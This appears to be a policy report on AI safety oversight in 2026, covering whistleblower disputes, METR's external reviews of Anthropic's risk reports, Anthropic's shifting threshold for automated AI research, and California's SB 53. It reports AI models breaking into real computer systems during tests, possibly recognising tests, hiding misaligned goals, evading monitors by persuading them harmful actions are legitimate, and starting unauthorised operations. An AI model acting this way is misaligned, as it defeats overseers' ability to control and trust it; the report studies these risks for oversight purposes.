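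Two disputes in 2026 could discourage other staff from reporting noncompliance. In one, a former xAI engineer sued the company in California in June, alleging that it had fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

The other dispute concerns OpenAI's dismissal of safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni two days after its president signed the White House commitment on independent audits. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026). Korbak had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. Balesni says the company told him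 he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, treats the dismissals as proof that self-policing fails. He co-leads AIWI, so he is hardly neutral, and the public evidence does not show who is right. But the case exposes a gap in the rules, because neither OpenAI's policy nor SB 53 expressly protects what staff tell outside evaluators. OpenAI's policy protects reports to government bodies and lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. A researcher who speaks too frankly to an outside evaluator can therefore rely only on the company's view of what their job allows.

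### When nobody has broken a rule

Reporting channels work best when a company secretly breaks a rule that is still in force, and are much less useful when the company changes the rule. Before May 2026, an Anthropic employee who believed that a model could "significantly help" people building novel biological weapons, and that the company was ignoring this, could have reported a breach. After Anthropic changed the wording to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, the same belief was no longer grounds for reporting a breach.

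Loosening a firm rule can also reduce legal protection for staff. Any employee can report a breach of a firm rule in a framework published under SB 53. Once the company loosens the rule, only covered employees can still object under that law, and they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic. SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about a developer's risks and compliance, so an employee who knows that the evidence is worse than the published account can still report that. OpenAI's broader definition of a safety concern also allows staff to challenge a loosened threshold, although they are guaranteed only a review.

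Habituation is harder to address because it affects the people who would have to report. A way to reach senior leaders might have helped the shuttle engineers who were still worried about the O-rings, but few people would have thought to use it for the foam strikes. Anthropic's missing classifiers pose a related difficulty because the contractor platforms kept no record of the traffic that should have raised concern.

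A company can search for staff concerns instead of waiting for reports. Anthropic used a Claude model to check its August Risk Report against internal messages, and the check revealed a disagreement among senior staff without any of them having to file a complaint. However, a search of messages can only find concerns that people still write down.

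## External reviewers and what they are allowed to see

Staff who have got used to a warning are unlikely to report it. External reviewers did not live through each small exception, so a result that insiders have come to accept may still look strange to them. If NASA had shown the full O-ring record to engineers from another industry in 1985, they might well have asked why hot gas was reaching the rings at all. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that a catastrophe would harm outside scientists too, but they gain far less than company staff from moving fast. Cotra works at METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments four times between October 2025 and October 2026.

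Preparing material for outside reviewers can help a company find incidents it missed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

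### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires external review only when a Risk Report meets two conditions. The report must cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research. It must also be "significantly redacted", meaning that someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the CEO, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each declare a report significantly redacted.

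This trigger is narrow, because a model that crossed only a biological weapons threshold would not set it off, however much Anthropic redacted. The company did not declare its research threshold met until November 2026, so the rule had not required it to commission any of METR's four reviews.

Since 29 April 2026 the Trust has also been able to require a public or private review of any Risk Report, or part of one, and the reviewers need its approval. This lets a body outside management bring in new reviewers long before a model is "highly capable", but the Trust has no duty to do so, and the public would learn nothing from a private review.

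Anthropic promises to choose reviewers who meet three tests:

- They have significant experience of testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and know how such tests can mislead. A model might, for example, behave well only because it has noticed the test.
- They have reasons to be candid. Teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies should not do the work.
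- They have no conflict of interest. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in their organisation, and these people also may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company.

The rule on personal ties is unusually specific, but the rule on income is loose. An organisation that earned 90% of its money from AI developers would not count as depending on them "entirely".

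Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic wants to move the review ahead of the Board's and the Trust's, but has not committed to doing so.

The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, although since July the company has been allowed to divide the sections among several reviewers. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct. The policy attaches no consequence to a critical review, so Anthropic does not have to answer it or delay anything because of it.

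About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check could catch a late Risk Report. It would do little against normalization of deviance, because it covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and according to Vaughan, NASA's managers had followed their procedures.

### Four reviews by METR

#### October 2025: the pilot

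Anthropic tried out external review before it had any such rule. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* practice for possible future obligations. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, if misaligned, would contribute to a later catastrophe through its own actions.

METR received the unredacted draft, a critique by an internal team, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed an autonomy threshold. It also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle over the report. Anthropic's redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods, and METR judged them justified.

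METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. An earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, after Anthropic revised its report in response to some of the criticism and answered other points in conversation. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also told readers that it had shared an estimate of how much more effective computing power went into Opus 4.

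External review is supposed to lead developers to fix their reports, but the improved text is then a worse guide than the first draft to how the company reasons when nobody is checking. Readers know how many issues METR originally raised only because METR included the count in a footnote.

#### March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6

For the next sabotage report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read a draft of the internal critique and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It found all five redactions reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could release some of the information in one of them with little downside.

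METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but raised two main objections. The model might have recognised that the alignment tests were artificial, which would make its good behaviour in them less reassuring. Anthropic also had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do alone, since it relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the tests.

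Private answers from Anthropic led METR to downgrade one objection and drop another. For example, Anthropic said that an automated scan for bad incentives in training had failed on 4 per cent of the training environments, but that staff had checked those by hand. Anthropic also said that an experiment testing whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had faults that probably exaggerated the model's skill. This left METR slightly less worried about the skill but slightly more worried that other experiments had similar faults. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second.

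METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is close to the inference Feynman criticised at NASA, and it is even weaker for a model that might hide what it does. The fourth break-in, which Anthropic discovered only in August, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened during a test, not public use, so METR's statement was accurate, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months.

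#### May 2026: a conclusion without enough evidence

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR examined that section with access to some non-public material. METR wrote in its updated review that it had no specific redactions to assess this time.

METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. The staff survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a reassuring "no". With 16 respondents, one answer is about 6 per cent of the sample.

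METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. The tests deserve more weight than the lack of reports. METR's ability to run experiments mattered because a reviewer that could only check Anthropic's reasoning would have had to find that the conclusion was "not shown".

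METR again expected Anthropic to correct the public report. As in March, it published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended that readers use the original. Because the first judgement remains public alongside the correction, it is harder for a developer to make the record look better afterwards.

#### October 2026: a review that Anthropic could have vetoed

METR published the fourth review, of the misalignment section in the August Risk Report, on 20 October. It was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. Anthropic's comments led to minor wording changes and an improvement in METR's methods, but did not change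 the conclusions.

The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported METR's harsh conclusions in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It did not trust Anthropic's methods to detect a high risk if there were one. The benchmark Anthropic used to measure a model's ability to evade monitoring missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, and models had since used such tactics in real incidents.

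The internal version also described past misbehaviour and how the monitors had responded. After reading it, METR thought two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and let people attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps.

To Anthropic's credit, it did not block a review that criticised both its methods and its redactions. But the veto still matters, because a reviewer who knows the developer can suppress a report has a reason to soften it beforehand, and if the developer does suppress one, nobody outside will know it existed.

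### Near-employee access

Anthropic had already announced different terms for future work in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Six METR employees received company hardware, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or, normally, the architecture of the models. The rest of METR is kept separate from their work. 春夏冬 sets out three levels of access and places METR at the highest.

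| Level | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic decides they need for a narrow investigation | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can remove information in agreed categories, and evaluators can comment on whether it should have |
| 3 | About as much as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Much the same as at level 2 |

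Anthropic can no longer block a report, but it makes the final decision on whether information falls into one of the agreed categories, so it can remove the evidence for a conclusion while leaving the conclusion in place. The main protection is METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether they mattered. METR used this right in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Readers soon needed that disclosure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

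Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside the largest banks. The comparison is apt for access, but METR's team is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

### The four-company pilot

METR had tried a different approach earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at each company's internal use of AI agents between 16 February and 16 March 2026, rather than at one model or one company's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the process:

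1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and information on how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and could have it redacted or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote a public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

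METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations despite security and monitoring, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

The design helps guard against drift in two ways. METR intended to repeat the exercise at regular intervals, which could produce a baseline for tracking changes over time. The Exercise's timing also does not depend on a release, when the pressure to reassure is greatest.

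The exercise's weakest point was that companies could leave silently at any time before they had approved the use of their information. The company with the worst results would have had the most reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It openly acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies influenced its choices. It set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

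### Other developers and professional auditors

OpenAI has given outsiders access for separate tasks. In October 2025 METR published its advice on the company's safety experiments for gpt-oss, along with OpenAI's response, and in June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach. In October 2026 one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, as a METR employee had done at Anthropic in March. These exercises can show that a particular safeguard fails, but they are less suited to showing that a company's overall idea of acceptable risk has shifted. OpenAI's framework lets its Safety Advisory Group decide whether to consult outside experts, so the framework has no counterpart to the Trust's power to require a review.

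Public authorities may fill some of the gaps, since the EU has rules on external evaluation and several governments run their own tests. In the United States, a voluntary White House commitment in September covered independent audits. Amodei went further in November, listing both auditing and embedded evaluators among five elements for a federal law.

Anthropic has also hired Accenture, a professional services firm. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic, and that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. A large firm could supply many more evaluators than a nonprofit can. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and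 that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government money would be better, but says neither source exists yet.

Accenture would survive losing this client, so it is less dependent than a small specialist would be, but it would still have commercial reasons to stay on good terms. It is unclear whether fees count as a "financial interest" under Anthropic's ban, which may not apply unless Accenture formally reviews a Risk Report.

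Cotra doubts that the field is ready for auditors. An auditor checks definite claims against accepted standards, and companies make few claims about the danger of losing control of AI that are precise enough to verify. She would rather have outsiders investigate like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other experts could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

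Her objection is convincing for questions such as whether a model has hidden goals, but weaker for ordinary safeguards. The claim "The classifiers run on every platform where people can use the model" is precise, and an auditor with a list of Anthropic's platforms could have found it false at any time between May 2025 and April 2026.

### How a reviewer can drift too

A review by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio shows how much reviewers depend on what the developer knows. SecureBio reviewed the biological and chemical section of Anthropic's February report. According to 春夏冬, it had the unredacted text, 110 pages of extra material and answers to more than 70 questions. In July it agreed that the risk from known weapons was very low but not negligible. A month later Anthropic disclosed the classifier gap and raised that rating to low. The February report had left out the contractor platforms,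 so even a careful reader was unlikely to find the problem. Embedded evaluators have a better chance of finding such gaps because they can look at systems that nobody thought to describe.

External reviewers also depend on staff who will talk to them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in September, whatever the true reason, may make employees elsewhere more guarded with outsiders.

Access is a bigger problem for METR than money. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on any single developer's fees. But it relies on the companies it assesses for model access and tokens, the units in which developers sell usage. A developer that dislikes METR's findings could stop cooperating.

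Few organisations could take METR's place. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persisted about the science and the field's independence. Relying on so few reviewers means that one organisation's blind spot can affect the assessment of several companies, and that a few organisations hold many companies' secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but such attacks give developers a fair reason to hold some material back.

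The hardest risk to detect is that reviewers adopt the developer's sense of what is normal. METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion in all four reviews, but the conclusion may have been right each time and METR's criticism grew sharper, so this is not evidence of capture. However, METR twice treated the absence of visible harm as reassuring. Deeper access also means that six people who work beside Anthropic's staff every day will be better informed, but they will experience many of the same small exceptions and become less like outsiders over time.

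Anthropic hopes eventually to have several evaluators at the highest level, each publishing its own analysis. It would help if they started at different times, because a team in its first month could reread the original reviews and ask what happened to each objection.

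## A threshold under pressure: automated AI research at Anthropic in 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems do much of the work of building better AI systems, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and it could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has built safeguards against them. Anthropic has had an alarm threshold for it since 2024. The company worded the threshold four different ways between March 2025 and July 2026, and declared it met in November 2026.

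### Two levels in March 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set two levels for automated AI research. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It reached the upper level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, a measure that combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods.

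Anthropic set the upper level at 1,000-fold progress in a year, or roughly two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate. It estimated that in that period the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold, and improvements after the main training run were worth about 3-fold. Multiplying the three gives roughly 35-fold a year. Two years at that rate is 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. The 3-fold figure was an informal estimate, and using 2-fold instead would have lowered the threshold to about 550-fold.

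The definition covered growth that Anthropic "projected" as well as growth it had observed, and it did not require AI to be the cause. Its baseline was a fixed period in the past, so outsiders could work out the target.

The lower level required ASL-3 security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks from models pursuing harmful aims. The upper level required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to protect against theft by states. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a level, it had to treat the model as having reached that level.

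By February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the lower threshold for automated AI research. It cleared Claude Opus 4.6 based largely on a small survey of its staff, and later that month it removed the lower threshold from its policy.

### One level in February, two routes in April

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a single level for automated AI research, which a model would cross once Anthropic determined that it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Under the old policy, a model counted as having crossed if Anthropic could not rule out that it had. The new policy reversed this burden of proof, so doubt alone no longer triggered anything. The immediate practical loss was small, because Anthropic already applied ASL-3 protections and had published reports on sabotage by its models.

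Readers soon noticed that the new sentence was ambiguous. Anthropic explained on its policy page that the sentence could refer to doubling the pace at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity. The two can differ greatly, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Version 3.1, from 2 April, settled on the pace of improvement and gave two routes to a crossing. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if either of these was true:

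- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- It observed or expected AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation also had to be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, so that continuing the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration".

According to the policy page, this update did not significantly change the policy's substance. The changelog more accurately described the new definition as one that "involves some substantive changes". The update replaced the fixed baseline of 2018–2024 with Anthropic's own estimate of how fast AI would improve if AI systems did no research, a rate nobody can observe. OpenAI's thresholds avoid this problem by comparing models with the tools of 2021 or the research pace of 2024.

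### What the July wording changed

The policy explains "double the rate of progress" with an example in which, in one year, computing power grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Two years at that rate bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled when a single year brings about 81-fold growth. A year of 18-fold growth would be only about 1.3 times the baseline rate, even though 18 is twice 9.

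In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic kept this example and added two conditions. First, progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest run the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. If that run had been 12-fold a year, the threshold would rise from 81-fold to 144-fold. Second, continuing the trend must now seem "likely" to bring even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it "could".

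The changelog describes the case Anthropic had in mind. Suppose AI keeps progress at 9-fold a year when it would otherwise have slowed to 3-fold. Since 3 × 3 is 9, one year now brings as much progress as two years would have without AI, and this arguably counts as a crossing under the April wording. Anthropic decided that it should not count, because a steady trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate.

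The table applies each wording to five invented cases. In all five, 9-fold a year is both the historical rate and the rate of the fastest earlier run. It is also the rate to expect without AI, except in the third case.

| Case | March 2025 | February 2026 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model can replace an entry-level researcher, but progress stays at 9-fold | Yes (lower level) | No | No | No |
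| AI doubles researchers' productivity, and progress rises to 18-fold | No | Unclear | No | No |
| AI keeps progress at 9-fold when it would have fallen to 3-fold | No | Unclear | Arguably | No |
| AI raises progress to 81-fold, and further acceleration is possible but not likely | Yes (upper level) | Probably | Yes | No |
| Anthropic expects AI to bring 81-fold progress next year and likely more after that, but has observed only 30-fold | Yes (upper level) | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

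The July revision is partly a fair correction. A threshold meant to catch runaway progress should not depend entirely on a guess about a world without AI, and a comparison with the fastest observed run is easier to check. But Anthropic also warns of another danger in its recommendations for this threshold. By the time the threshold is reached, AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger grows with the share of the work AI does, whether or not progress is accelerating.

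The timing is also a reason for suspicion. The next Risk Report covered the company's models up to 15 July, and the new wording took effect a week before that date. Anthropic's own figures for 15 July turned out to be very close to the limit.

### A factor just under two

Anthropic published that report on 14 August. In it, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into its production systems (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026) and that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to The Next Web, the clearest tests could no longer measure improvement because models had reached the maximum score. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly, though it planned to reserve for internal use one model more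 powerful than its best public one.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR disclosed about the private version of the report, which was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Applied to the policy's example, 1.97 times the baseline rate is about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold, a difference too small for any measurement of AI progress to detect.

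In its review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

Anthropic's public statement was therefore defensible as a best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the limit. The 2025 rule would have required the company to show that its models were below the threshold, and a central estimate just under two would hardly have shown that.

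### METR's estimate of the speed-up

On the same day, METR published a broader assessment covering the period up to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed some fifteen employees, and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and did not request access to the unreleased models.

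Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval reflects only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than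 its rivals' are.

This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That reading is hard to sustain once the internal models are included. The forum user dprkay, who redrew METR's graph, found in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) that a jump followed by a more modest acceleration, to 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fits the data quite well.

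METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. It thought other factors unrelated to AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher described trying many more ideas because AI could now implement them much faster than the day or two this used to take. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, but the contrast between 12 and 2 illustrates why Anthropic had to clarify the February wording.

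METR's central estimate of "twice as fast" doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because METR compared the present pace with the past, whereas the policy compares it with the pace expected without AI. If the old pace is 1, the present pace is 2. If AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and the present pace is only about 1.7 times that. On the same assumption, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the old pace to cross the threshold. That is still within the range that would not have surprised METR, and the 80 per cent figure is a guess.

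Even METR's staff interpreted the threshold differently. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it.

A later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the measurements will become less reliable. The rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". An alarm threshold based on the rate of progress needs a long series of comparable results, which stops being useful once models reach the maximum score on the tests.

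### The determination appears in a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and a prospectus has to warn investors of risks. Its successive drafts became the main public record of what the company thought about the threshold. Zinner compared three of them:

- **26 October:** Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warned that the company might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards.
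- **2 November:** The first amendment admitted that this had already happened in the past. It also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted the new safety text among the quarterly results.
- **10 November:** The second amendment announced that Anthropic had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

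One day before the second amendment, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. This is compatible with the prospectus, which assessed the company's direction rather than a single model. But someone who read only the system card would have thought that no alarm had been triggered.

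Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. The policy does not require a prompt announcement. It is odd that the public had to learn of a threshold crossing from a document written for prospective shareholders.

### An earlier alarm that is harder to check

Zinner argues that it makes sense to let expectations trigger the threshold. Benchmark results lag behind research, because the research behind a model is finished by the time anyone can test it. A company that waits for several generations of results may act only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration supports this argument.

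The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the alarm. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from communicating. A reviewer can recalculate the figures for an observed doubling, as METR did with 1.97, but has to judge the company's forecast when the doubling is only expected.

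In this case Anthropic used its discretion to declare a crossing, the opposite of what habituation would lead one to expect. But it could use the same discretion to wait. A company that expected a rate of 1.9 instead of 2 would have nothing to declare, and few outsiders could object. The policy also doesn't specify what happens if the expected acceleration does not come. Anthropic could reduce both problems by giving METR its dated forecasts and letting METR publish a comparison with the results some months later.

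### What the crossing required

In the March 2025 policy, "dramatic acceleration" would have required security strong enough to stop theft by states. Version 3.4 moves that standard to the recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone. The company's own plans at the threshold are:

- to complete ambitious research projects on security
- to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything"
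- to assess its models' alignment systematically
- to become better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes
- to publish Risk Reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer.

Anthropic had made progress on the security, jailbreak and review plans before November. Logging is perhaps the most urgent item on the list. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that as Claude takes over more work, the company might "lose visibility" into processes that people could then find hard to understand or control.

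The policy requires no pause. Its rules on delay and mandatory external review apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold. The company has declared the threshold met but has not named a model that meets it, so on a literal reading the external review requirement does not yet apply. The rules on delay also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so they could already apply, but only if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals or those rivals are clearly safe.

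Letting Anthropic declare a crossing early was supposed to give it time to prepare, but the strictest duties don't apply until it identifies a model. This is a serious gap, which an amendment could close by also requiring the review when Anthropic declares a crossing based on expectation.

Anthropic said in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. In the Mythos 5.2 card, it also promised more information on trends in acceleration. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last one, and should show what difference the determination has made. In late November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models.

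### The dispute over the redactions

The loudest objections have been about the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment. According to METR, the company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR warned that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is now its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the post, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

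His argument has some force. A detailed account of how AI speeds up AI research would also show others how to do it, so publishing one could worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the argument supports withholding methods more than it supports withholding forecasts. A predicted benchmark score gives a rival little practical help, although it might reveal Anthropic's commercial plans.

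In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the central finding significant despite the redactions, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He adds that regulators would first have to decide what counts as AI-driven self-improvement. That will probably be hard, judging by Anthropic's four wordings.

Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary to get a report at all. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the forecasts without revealing them to competitors, and Anthropic would not decide what the legislators see.

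## California's SB 53 and incident reporting in the American states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risk from models they use internally. These summaries give state officials some evidence of the kind that companies keep from the public and that Congress could subpoena. Developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents.

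SB 53 is the milder successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a "kill switch" for shutting models down. An earlier version of SB 53 also included annual audits, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law has none. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

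### Who and what the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large one if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must report incidents, but the fines apply only to large ones.

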